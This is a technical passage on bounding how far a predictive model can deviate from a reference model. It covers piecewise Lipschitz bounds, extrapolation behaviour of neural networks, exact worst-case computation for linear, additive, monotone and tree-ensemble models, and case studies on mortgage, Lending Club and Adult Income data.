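| Linear model | 1 | length of the weight vector |
| Tree with a linear model in each leaf | one per leaf | length of that leaf's weight vector |
| Oblique tree | one per leaf | 0 |

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules that returns the output of the first rule the input satisfies. An oblique tree splits on weighted sums of features, such as 0.6 times the debt-to-income ratio plus 0.4 times the loan-to-value ratio, instead of on one feature at a time. Wei and colleagues list oblique trees among models that are not piecewise constant, but an oblique tree with a single value in each leaf is piecewise constant too, and its slanted cuts only change the shape of the pieces, which are no longer boxes.

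### One known value per piece

The piece-by-piece bound for local constants also works for a piecewise Lipschitz difference function g of any order β. Let xᵢ be the queried input in piece i, cᵢ the piece's constant and rᵢ the greatest distance from xᵢ to any other input in the piece. Then

maximum deviation ≤ max over i of [ |g(xᵢ)| + cᵢ · rᵢ^β ].

Consider a difference function with three pieces and β = 1:

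| Piece | Known deviation | Constant | Radius | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |

The maximum deviation is 0.30, and it occurs in the piece where the function is flat. If the analyst had queried only A and B, the formula would have given 0.22, which is too low. As with the insurer's duplicated $100 fee, a constant of zero does not determine the size of the deviation. Without a value from C, the deviation is limited only by the fact that two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

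An analyst with the tree's formula can read off the value in every leaf, but one who can only query the model may not know that a leaf exists. If a leaf fills one thousandth of the region, there is about a 37 percent chance that 1,000 queries at random points will all miss it.

A limit on the size of the jumps can replace a missing value. Suppose no jump exceeds J and a straight line of length s from a known input crosses k borders. With β = 1, the output changes by at most c·s + k·J along the line, where c is the largest constant of any piece the line passes through. Few model types have such a limit, since most tree-growing methods allow neighbouring leaves to have quite different values.

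### Overlapping the pieces of two models

The difference between two models f and f₀ can jump wherever either of them jumps. It is guaranteed to be Lipschitz only where a single piece of f overlaps a single piece of f₀, so if f has m₁ pieces and f₀ has m₀, the difference can have up to m₀·m₁ pieces. Wei and colleagues' reference tree for mortgages has 8 leaves, and one of the trees they compare with it has 50, so their difference can have up to 400 pieces.

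With one feature, overlaying three intervals on four produces at most six pieces, far fewer than twelve. Three intervals have two borders between them and four have three, so the overlay has at most five borders. With two features, the count can reach twelve, because if f cuts a square into vertical strips and f₀ cuts it into horizontal ones, every strip of f crosses every strip of f₀.

This matters most when a developer compares two versions of a large model. Two trees with 3,000 leaves each could have up to nine million overlapping pairs of leaves, although many pairs will not overlap. On each overlap, the constant for the difference between the models is at most the sum of the two models' constants there, which is zero for two ordinary trees.

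### Does the characterisation pick out interpretable models?

A full decision tree of depth 12 has 4,096 leaves. Its Lipschitz constant is zero inside each leaf, but the tree is too large for anyone to take in at once, so Wei and colleagues' requirement of few pieces rightly excludes it. Such trees can also deviate a great deal. On the mortgage data, the maximum deviation was small for a 10-leaf tree and rose quickly as leaves were added. One likely reason is that each leaf of a larger tree averages fewer past applicants, so its value can lie closer to 0 or 1.

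A second test case is the neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through max(0, x). For a given input, the units whose weighted sum is positive are on, and the rest return zero. As long as the set of units that are on doesn't change, the whole network is a linear function. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes the region for each linear piece as the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to list.

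Most of those patterns probably never occur. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) notes that theoretical counts usually rely on extreme constructions, and that researchers suspect the average network is far from them. A small network with a single input feature has few pieces in any case. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fits curves with one layer of twelve hidden units, which allows at most twelve kinks and thirteen pieces.

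A ReLU network, like the deep tree, has many pieces, but it never jumps between them. Its Lipschitz constant over the whole region is the largest gradient length in any piece, as Loukas and colleagues note. An analyst can therefore meet the requirement of few pieces by treating the entire region as one piece, with a single known value and a large c. Wei and colleagues set no upper limit on c, so taken literally, their assumption admits every ReLU network with m = 1. They also say that their analysis would apply to neural networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, which are no easier to read than other networks.

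The additive models with bins have the opposite problem. With ten features and 32 bins for each, the step functions divide the input space into 32¹⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵, and the model has no finite Lipschitz constant because its output can jump between neighboring boxes. Yet a person can read the model from ten graphs and easily compute its extremes one feature at a time.

A pricing model that charges $5,000 for each unit of a single risk score has one piece and one weight, so anyone can read it. Yet within ten units of a typical customer's score, it can charge $50,000 more than that customer pays. The characterisation allows this because readability depends on the number of weights, while the deviation depends on their size.

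The piecewise bound requires a list of pieces, a constant for each and a known value in each. These are often easy to find in a readable model, but a black box with a proven constant can provide them too. Even when a readable model provides all of them, its maximum may still be alarming.

### Beyond the training data

When an input region extends well past the training examples, the type of model matters more there than how well it fitted the data. Suppose an insurer trains two models on homes worth up to $900,000 and uses both to price a premium for a $5 million home. A decision tree has no splits above $900,000, so it returns the premium from its leaf for the most expensive homes, say $1,800. A linear model that adds $2 per $1,000 of value returns $8,200 more than at $900,000. An additive model with bins behaves like the tree, because its last bin has no upper limit.

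Whether the flat tree model or the sloping linear model deviates more depends on the reference. If the reference is a constant $1,800, the tree's deviation at the $5 million home is zero. If the reference is an older linear formula with the same slope as the new linear model, $2 per $1,000, the tree falls further below it as home value rises, while the new linear model stays a constant distance from it.

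*TabularMath* (2026) tests prediction methods on 100 families of arithmetic problems in table form, including queries whose correct answers lie outside the training range. The tree ensembles, which extrapolate flatly and could not return anything above the training maximum, answered at most 0.2 percent of these queries correctly.

**ReLU networks.** Early theory dealt with inputs very far from the origin. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so along any fixed direction it eventually enters a last piece and is linear from there on. Hein and colleagues studied classifiers that convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, a many-class version of the logistic function. They showed that, under a very mild condition, the probability of one class tends to 1 in almost every direction. They also showed that networks built from bell-shaped units centred on fixed points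 assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Such a classifier saturates. Suppose a mortgage model's log-odds rise by 2 per unit of distance. Five units beyond an applicant with a 50 percent chance of approval, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The probability's slope there is below 0.0001 per unit, so someone checking only the local Lipschitz constant would see no problem, even though the output is almost as far from 50 percent as it can get.

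The argument from a last piece does not show how far from the training data that piece begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it can begin close by. They fitted straight lines to networks' predictions along directions leading out of the training range, and the lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation. They also proved that in an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, the slope along any such direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

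The slope it settles to may be wrong. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their idealised network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the data were much larger when one feature had the same value in every training example. This matters when a developer trains a model only on men and then includes women in the input region, because the training data contain no information about how the output should change with sex.

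**Other activation functions.** Many recent papers are about which networks' outputs keep growing outside the training interval and which level off. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that interval. The ReLU network kept roughly the slope it had at the edge, about 6, so at x = 6 it would return about 27, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network, whose units are bounded in both directions, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in the training interval was 9. A bounded network can therefore go well outside the range of its training outputs before it saturates.

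They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but a network usually contains units facing both ways, and in 14 of 15 trained networks the output grew on both sides. One of these networks returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000 at both points. These outputs deviate widely from zero, but the network's error is that its output grows too slowly to match the true curve.

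**Networks that revert to a constant.** *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, large networks' predictions often converge to a constant, close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. This need not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which requires an unbounded input space. They point out that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are limited.

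Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings similarly, by restricting the claim of unlimited growth to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. They add that reverting to a constant may be more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling prediction than an absurd one.

Layer normalisation, or layer norm, shifts and rescales the values in a hidden layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained until they converge. Without layer norm, the output averaged over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets. With one layer norm anywhere in the network, this average is bounded over the entire input space for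 any finite training set. Because the theorem concerns an average, it does not directly bound the output of any one finite network. The paper also shows that the architecture alone does not guarantee a bound, because some of the weights that fit the training data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs.

For a finite network with fixed weights, we can bound the output directly. After layer norm, a layer of n units has an ℓ2 length of at most √n for any input, which is about 11.3 for 128 units. If no connection bypasses this layer, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant K and returns v when all n values are zero, the output is at most |v| + K·√n in absolute value.

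Layer norm limits the range in this way, but it can make a network steeper. Suppose a layer has two units with values a and −a. Dividing by their standard deviation turns these into 1 and −1 if a is positive and into −1 and 1 if a is negative, however small a is, so the output jumps when a changes sign. Software usually adds a small constant before dividing, which replaces the jump with a very steep but finite slope. A developer who wants a small Lipschitz constant and one who only wants bounded outputs may therefore disagree about whether to use layer norm.

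In Ziomek and colleagues' experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer norm soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones, using R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Networks with layer norm scored 0.50 and plain networks 0.31. But boosted trees, which also have bounded outputs, scored 0.27, so boundedness alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ziomek and colleagues caution that a bounded prediction need not be correct, and that for some data a model should continue a linear trend.

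**Pretrained models for tables.** Architecture is a less reliable guide to how these newer models extrapolate. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), version 2 keeps its predictions within or close to the range of the outputs it has been given, because its pretraining tasks seldom required anything else. In *TabularMath*, version 2.5 followed trends beyond the training range, with a median R² of 0.76, but gave the exact answer to only 7.8 percent of the out-of-range queries. Analysts should probably test each version's extrapolation separately.

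If a model's Lipschitz constant also holds outside the training data, it limits how far the output there can differ from a known value at the edge of the data. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) applies this idea to a network that approximates a target function on a unit cube, using the smoothness of both functions to limit how much the error can grow outside the cube. The paper proves that a network at least as smooth as its target exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

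Loukas and colleagues prove a link between a ReLU network's slopes in pieces that contain no training examples and its slopes in pieces that do. Networks whose parameters change slowly during training have bounded slopes over a larger part of the input space. For the insurer, such a bound would have to cover the whole path from the data to the $5 million home, because a steep piece anywhere along it could invalidate a bound based only on slopes near the data.

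## Linear, additive and tree models: what sets their extremes

An analyst who has a model's formula can often compute the maximum deviation exactly instead of bounding it. The amount of computation depends on how the formula combines the features. A linear model needs only one line of arithmetic, but the computation for a large forest of decision trees may take too long to be practical.

### Linear models

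A linear model returns f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, with the same weights everywhere. Over a ball of radius r around an input c, its highest and lowest outputs are

f(c) ± r · ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖*, the dual norm of the weights, is the gradient length that goes with the ball's distance (for an ℓ∞ ball, the sum of the absolute weights). To reach the highest output in an ℓ∞ ball, move every feature by r, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. In an ℓ2 ball, move a distance r in the direction of the weight vector. In an ℓ1 ball, spend the whole of r on the feature with the largest absolute weight.

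Suppose a mortgage model uses only debt-to-income ratio, z₁, and income, z₂, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Its log-odds of approval are

s = 1 − 2z₁ + 0.5z₂.

The reference is a constant probability of 0.70, and the region is the box in which both features lie between −1 and 1. At the centre s is 1, and the absolute weights add up to 2.5, so s runs from −1.5 to 3.5:

| Input (z₁, z₂) | Log-odds | Probability | Deviation from 0.70 |
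|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.518 |
| (−1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.271 |

The maximum deviation is 0.518, and it belongs to an applicant with high debts and a low income.

The Lipschitz bound from the centre is looser because it applies the logistic function's steepest slope all the way from the centre to the corner. At the centre, the model returns 0.731, a deviation of 0.031. The logistic function's slope is at most ¼, so the probability changes by at most 2.5/4 = 0.625 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and the bound is 0.031 + 0.625 = 0.656. An analyst can avoid this looseness by finding the extremes of the log-odds first and converting only those two numbers into probabilities.

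Which applicant is the worst case also depends on the scale. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, which is 2.35 above the lower extreme and 2.65 below the upper one. If the lender measures deviation in log-odds, the worst case is therefore the opposite corner, an applicant with low debts and a high income whom the model approves too confidently.

Categorical features need separate treatment because exactly one of the 0/1 variables that encode each feature equals 1. Suppose three property types have weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Switching type can change the log-odds by at most 1.1, but the dual norm sums the absolute weights and gives a bound of 1.3. Wei and colleagues therefore pick the best allowed category for each categorical feature and use the dual norm only for the continuous ones. If the region is some other convex set, maximising a linear function over it is a convex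 optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

### Additive models

An additive model computes a score S(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), with one function per feature, and may pass it through a fixed increasing function such as the logistic. Wei and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers any set of inputs on which the reference has a constant value y₀. On such a set, the model's output deviates most from y₀ where S is highest or lowest.

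The deviation is zero at a score where the model returns y₀. Raising or lowering the score from there moves the output in the same direction, and D never shrinks as the output moves further from y₀. So the analyst needs only the highest and lowest scores, converts both into outputs and keeps the larger deviation, as in the worked example.

In a box, the value of one feature places no restriction on the others. The highest score is therefore a sum of separate maxima:

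max over the box of S(x) = max f₁(x₁) + … + max f_d(x_d).

The lowest score is the sum of the per-feature minima. Finding it takes 320 lookups for a model with ten features and 32 bins for each. The work grows with the number of categories for a categorical feature, and with the number of pieces for a spline (a curve made of polynomial pieces). Adding a feature adds one more search instead of multiplying the total.

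The gap between the highest and lowest scores equals the sum of the individual curves' ranges. With many curves, that gap can be large even if each range is moderate.

The formula requires the region to be a box. Over a disc of radius 1, the maximum of x₁ + x₂ is √2, about 1.41, but adding the separate maxima gives 2, because no input in the disc has both features equal to 1. For other regions, Wei and colleagues suggest using the smallest box that contains the region, which gives an upper bound.

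A decision tree reference is constant on each leaf, so the analyst finds the highest and lowest scores on each leaf and keeps the largest deviation from the reference. An eight-leaf tree needs sixteen of these calculations. If the region is a union of balls, the analyst repeats them for every pair of a ball and a leaf that overlap.

If the reference is also additive and both models return their scores directly, the difference is additive too, and the same formula applies. Two models that return probabilities are harder to compare, because the same gap in log-odds can mean a large or small gap in probability. Wei and colleagues solve this case only for deviations measured in log-odds. Their result still bounds the difference in probability, because two log-odds a fixed distance apart differ most in probability when they are centered on zero. If the log-odds never differ by more than 3, the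 probabilities never differ by more than 0.635.

**Curves made of neural networks.** In a neural additive model, each curve is a small neural network with a single input, so there is no table of values to look up. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) finds each curve's lowest value with a verifier, a program that proves or refutes a claim about a network over a whole interval. The search starts with a lower and an upper limit on the minimum, and the verifier checks whether the curve stays above their midpoint. Either answer halves the gap between the limits, so ten checks reduce a gap of 4 to about 0.004. The searches for different curves can run in parallel.

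Bassan and colleagues use these minima to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision. Adding the minima up also gives the lowest score. If each of d minima is known to within ε, their sum is known to within d·ε. People usually inspect such models by plotting each curve at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues give an example in which the samples miss a dip deep enough to reverse the model's decision.

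**Interactions.** Many additive models also include terms that depend on two features jointly, and then the separate maxima may no longer be compatible. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give a small example with two terms that share a yes-or-no feature, x₂:

| x₂ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

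The sum is 1 for either value of x₂. Minimising each term separately gives −4, because the first term is smallest at x₂ = 0 and the second at x₂ = 1. This is a valid lower bound, but it is far below the sum's actual value.

With only a few interactions, an analyst can try every value of the shared features and optimise the rest separately. If any pair of features may interact, the exact problem includes max-cut, the task of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-cut is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Refaeli and colleagues prove a similar result about explaining a decision by the smallest set of features that guarantees it. Finding this set is easy for purely additive networks, but becomes as hard as for general neural networks once terms can join even a fixed, small number of features.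 It is tractable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

### Monotone models

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with the others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. If a model is monotone in every feature, its highest output over a box is at one corner and its lowest is at the opposite corner. For example, if a mortgage model's approval probability rises with income and falls with debt, the probability is highest at the corner with the most income and least debt, and lowest at the opposite corner. Two evaluations are therefore enough to find the extremes, however the features interact, even if the model is a neural network.

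Two monotone models are harder to compare, because their difference may not be monotone. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and x² both rise and agree at both ends, but they differ by 0.25 at the midpoint. The corners still give a bound. If both functions rise, f − f₀ on any interval is at most f at the upper end minus f₀ at the lower end. This bound is 1 over the whole interval, but if the interval is split into equal pieces, the largest bound on any piece is 0.35 with ten pieces and 0.26 with a hundred.

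A monotonic model's worst case is easy to find but can still be large. Kumar (2026) shows this in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, using data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The models predict whether the ground slid sideways at each of 7,291 sites. Their inputs are groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank. A positive log-odds score predicts sliding.

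Kumar checked four rules over the whole box of inputs. One requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. The other three cap the output, and one of these forbids predicting sliding wherever the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models with one step function per feature and, here, some pairwise terms.

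| Model | Test accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| Boosted trees, monotone in three features | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| EBM, monotone in shaking only | 70.5% | 1 of 4 |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

Constraining the shaking feature was enough to satisfy the shaking rule but not the ceilings. Even a predicted risk that falls steadily with groundwater depth can be too high at 5 metres. With all four features constrained, the EBM also satisfied two of the ceilings but lost a lot of accuracy. None of the 33 variants Kumar trained achieved both full compliance and more than 80 percent accuracy. However, the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so learning a pattern peculiar to that earthquake can raise the unconstrained models' accuracy. The constraints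 might reduce accuracy less on data from a different earthquake.

### Two decision trees

In this example, two trees use only debt-to-income ratio. The new tree returns 0.9 for ratios up to 45 percent and 0.3 above that. The reference tree returns 0.8 for ratios up to 52 percent and 0.2 above that.

| New tree's leaf | Reference's leaf | Overlap | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 45% (0.9) | up to 52% (0.8) | up to 45% | 0.1 |
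| above 45% (0.3) | up to 52% (0.8) | 45% to 52% | 0.5 |
| above 45% (0.3) | above 52% (0.2) | above 52% | 0.1 |
| up to 45% (0.9) | above 52% (0.2) | none | – |

Both trees are constant on each overlap, so the maximum deviation is the largest entry, 0.5. The new tree's highest value and the reference tree's lowest differ by 0.7, but no applicant falls into both of those leaves.

Wei and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that, in general, the maximum deviation between two trees can be found by comparing their outputs once for each pair of leaves that overlap inside the region. If each split uses a single feature, every leaf is a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature. The maximum deviation therefore depends on the leaf values and on which leaves overlap, so a pair of leaves with very different values can set it however small their overlap is.

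This probably explains why the maximum deviation of the mortgage trees stayed the same as the radius grew. Once one test applicant lies in the worst overlap, a larger region can't increase the maximum deviation.

### Tree ensembles

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and a boosted ensemble adds them up. Each input falls into one leaf of every tree, so the ensemble's output is the same for all inputs that share the same leaf in every tree. The analyst has to find the combination of overlapping leaves, one from each tree, that gives the largest deviation.

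*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) turned this into a graph problem. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their leaves' boxes overlap. Leaves that all overlap each other form a clique, a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. The method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them have a point in common. So for each clique with one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all of those leaves. To compare the ensemble with a tree-shaped reference, Wei and colleagues add the reference to the graph as one more tree.

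There may be far too many cliques to list. For an ensemble of K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives a worst-case running time proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. The term nᴷ counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The term (2Kn)ᵈ arises because the trees split each feature at a limited number of places, which divides the input space into a grid. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, nᴷ is about 10¹⁵⁰, while (2Kn)ᵈ is about 2 × 10¹⁵ with four features but larger than nᴷ with 100 features.

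**Upper and lower bounds.** Suppose an ensemble adds up three trees that depend on one feature x, and the reference is a constant zero:

| Tree | Value for low x | Value for high x | Split at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7 |

Adding each tree's highest value gives an upper bound of 1.2. No input reaches it, because tree 1 gives its highest value only when x is at least 5, and tree 2 only when x is below 3. The search next fixes a leaf of tree 1. If x is 5 or more, the total is at most 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. An input of 6 reaches this total, so the maximum is at least 0.9. If x is below 5, the total is at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. This branch can't improve on the value already found, so the search can drop it, and the maximum is 0.9.

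Wei and colleagues' search does the same at a larger scale, with upper bounds adapted from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. For each tree it hasn't reached, the search takes the most extreme leaf that overlaps all the leaves chosen so far. It doesn't check whether these extreme leaves overlap one another, so the total can be too high but never too low. Every complete clique gives a deviation that some input attains. If time runs out, the true maximum lies between the largest deviation found and the highest upper bound among the branches still open.

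Merging trees also gives an upper bound. In the example, merging trees 1 and 2 produces a single tree that returns 0.6 below 3, 0.3 from 3 to 5, and 0.6 from 5 upwards. Its highest value plus tree 3's is 0.9, so one merger lowers the bound from 1.2 to the true maximum. In general, merging more trees tightens the bound further, but the merged trees can have very many leaves.

A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so its output cannot exceed the average of the trees' highest values. It usually stays below that average because the trees reach their highest values at different inputs. A boosted ensemble adds its trees' outputs, so each new tree can raise the maximum by as much as its highest leaf value. Boosting software usually multiplies every leaf value by a small learning rate, which shrinks each tree's contribution, but training more trees to compensate partly offsets this reduction.

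**Logical solvers.** Kumar wrote each ensemble as a set of nested if-then-else expressions and passed it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any input satisfies a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The unconstrained boosted model had 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, and the solver checked each of the four rules within a second. One rule forbids predicting sliding at sites with weak shaking more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face. A grid of 1.6 billion inputs contained no violation, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a range of distances about 5 metres wide, narrower than the grid spacing. Such a model has no Lipschitz constant, so its values at grid points don't limit its output between them.

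Checking the same rule on the unconstrained EBM took 1,331 seconds. The model's six pairwise terms made up most of the solver's input, which suggests that interactions can make a nominally additive model slower to verify than an ensemble of trees.

A solver of this kind returns any violation it finds, which may not be the worst. For the groundwater rule, Kumar reports violations by the same boosted model with log-odds of 0.065, 1.405 and 2.31. To find the maximum, an analyst would have to repeat the query with rising thresholds until the solver proves that no input exceeds the last one. The violation found for the fully constrained EBM had log-odds of 0.012, at a site with moderate slope and shaking, and Kumar therefore describes the model as breaking the groundwater rule by a thin margin. If the model is monotone in all four features, its log-odds are at least as high at the corner with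 the steepest slope and strongest shaking, and may be much higher. Evaluating the model once at that corner would show whether the margin is thin.

Monotonicity can also reduce the solver's running time. If the output of every tree rises with shaking, so does their sum, so Kumar checked the 100 trees of the constrained model one at a time. This took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole ensemble. The shortcut can confirm monotonicity but can't rule it out, because a sum may be monotone even if one of its trees is not.

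Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for a fault called a glitch, where the output drops and recovers, or rises and falls back, as one feature increases slightly. A glitch involves three inputs, and its size is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In a model with Lipschitz constant L, this size is at most L/2, because the middle input is within half that distance of one of the outer two.

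Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a model that predicts breast cancer from measurements of cells. As the average number of concave points on the cell outlines rose, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently judged this an anomaly. A search for the maximum deviation could easily miss such a fault because the output may stay within its usual range. Detecting glitches is NP-complete (as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check) even for trees of depth 4. In practice, their program handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.

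Later work also compares one ensemble with another. *PINE* (2026) removes trees from a boosted ensemble to reduce the computation it needs, and verifies that the smaller version makes the same predictions throughout a region calibrated to contain typical inputs. The guarantee may weaken if the data change or the solver stops before proving its answer optimal. The region is also much smaller than one containing every possible applicant, so rare inputs outside it don't prevent pruning, but they aren't checked either.

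### Case studies on mortgage and income data

Wei and colleagues applied the exact methods to US mortgage applications from 2018, 2.26 million loans from Lending Club, and Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. On each dataset, the reference was a decision tree with eight leaves, and the deviation was the absolute difference between the tree's predicted probability and the model's.

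For the mortgage data, the researchers kept applications for conventional loans to buy a single-family main home, removed all demographic columns and took a 10 percent sample. Lenders had approved nearly 93 percent of these applications, so the researchers gave denials more weight in training and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on approved and on denied applications. The reference tree scored 70.9 percent. Logistic regression reached 67.6 percent at best, and the additive models, EBMs without pairwise terms, reached 72.3 percent.

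These studies examine fixed models. Wei and colleagues trained one model for each setting and reported no error bars, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. Their code is proprietary, which makes the results hard to check.

The model setting for logistic regression was the strength of a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. On the mortgage data, where the maximum deviation grew with this sum, it ranged from 0.4 to 23.2. The number of bins in the additive models made little difference on either Adult Income or the mortgage data.

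Extra leaves raised the trees' maximum deviation more slowly on Adult Income than on the mortgage data. On Adult Income, it was 0.114 for trees with nine and ten leaves and remained moderate up to 26 leaves. The deviation depends on the values in the leaves, so the number of leaves is only a rough guide to it.

As the number of trees in a random forest grew, the upper bound on the deviation fell on the Adult Income data but stayed at about 0.7 on the Lending Club data. Wei and colleagues suggest that the bound fell because averaging over more trees makes the forest smoother. The evidence is weaker than for the other models because they stopped each search after two hours and used the best bounds found by then. Complete cliques were also harder to find in larger forests, so the lower bounds were less informative. The falling upper bound shows that a large forest's worst case is limited, but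 it doesn't prove that the worst case fell unless a smaller forest's true maximum is above the larger forest's bound.

The printed pseudocode keeps a running maximum of the upper bounds seen so far, which is valid after an early stop only if the search opens the branch with the highest bound first. Wei and colleagues recommend that order, but without the code a reader can't confirm that the experiments used it.

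As the region grew, the deviation for logistic regression and additive models jumped at an ℓ∞ radius of 1, where categories become free to change. On the mortgage data, the jump brought the additive model's deviation to its maximum over the entire input space.

On the Lending Club data, the additive models deviated much less than logistic regression, apparently because their curves can level off. Over the whole input space, logistic regression gave its lowest log-odds at a debt-to-income ratio of 999 percent, the top of the allowed range. The additive model's curve is flat from 27.8 to 999 percent, so it reached its minimum at any ratio in that range.

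Wei and colleagues also examined the inputs that produced the largest deviations. Because an additive model's score is a sum, they could rank the features by their contributions. On Adult Income, the largest contribution came from capital loss, a person's reported investment losses. As the radius grew, the worst-case capital loss settled between $1,598 and $1,759, where the model's curve dips oddly. People who report capital losses usually do so to offset gains and tend to have high incomes, so a low value there makes little sense. Wei and colleagues think the dip may be an artefact that deserves investigation. Someone studying the graph could also have noticed it, but the maximisation found it automatically and showed that it affects the largest deviations.

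On the mortgage data, the cases where the additive model most exceeded the reference tree all involved applicants who had debt-to-income ratios above 52 percent and had requested a preapproval. The tree gives a low probability of approval at those ratios, while the additive model counts the preapproval request strongly in the applicant's favour. A lending expert might decide that the tree is right to reject such applicants even if they requested a preapproval.

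**A desirable deviation.** The additive model fell furthest below the reference in a leaf where the tree returns 0.652 for everyone. Among the test applicants, the gap was largest for someone with an income of $77,000, a home worth $415,000 and a loan of 95 percent of its value. At a radius of only 0.1, the worst case had an income of at most $28,500, a home worth $120,000 and a loan slightly larger than the home's value. At a radius of 0.4, the debt-to-income ratio reached 52 percent, the edge of the leaf.

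The additive model gives this applicant a much lower chance than the tree does, and an expert may well agree with the additive model. The deviation is large because the reference tree gives strong and weak applicants the same answer.

Wei and colleagues compared accuracy and maximum deviation on the Adult Income dataset at a radius of 0.2. As models became more complex, their accuracy at first improved while their maximum deviation rose only moderately or not at all. Beyond a certain point, accuracy stopped improving but the deviation kept rising. The largest trees lost accuracy while their deviations remained high.

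The logistic regressions show that a model can leave the second regime with little loss of accuracy. When a stronger penalty reduced the sum of their absolute weights from 79.1 to 12.9, accuracy stayed at 85.2 percent. At a sum of 7.4, it was 84.8 percent. If the penalty shrinks the weights of the continuous features in proportion, cutting the sum by a factor of six also cuts how far those features can move the log-odds within an ℓ∞ ball by about a factor of six.

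Adding bins lowered the robust accuracy of the additive models on Adult Income, although ordinary accuracy rose slightly. Wei and colleagues measured robust accuracy as the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly for every input within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. The maximum deviation doesn't measure this effect. Finer staircases can fit more abrupt changes between nearby inputs, which can reverse a decision even when the highest and lowest steps stay the same.

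## Finding the worst case by querying the model

The exact methods need the model's formula. A lender that buys its credit model from a vendor may have only an online service that takes an applicant's features and returns a score. The lender can submit as many applicants as it likes, real or invented, but it never sees the weights or the leaves, so the model is a black box. To look for the maximum deviation, the lender picks an input, computes the difference g between the two models' outputs there, and uses the result to choose the next input. The largest deviation may be positive or negative, so the lender has to search for the highest value of g and the highest value of −g. The two searches work the same way, so this section describes only the first.

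### A spike between the queries

Suppose the lender tries 1,000 evenly spaced values of a single feature between 0 and 1, and g is zero at every one of them. The function could be zero everywhere, or it could have a spike of height 0.9 between two neighbouring queries, which are about 0.001 apart. Both functions give the same 1,000 answers, so the lender can't tell which one it has. With more queries, the spike would have to be narrower, but it could still exist.

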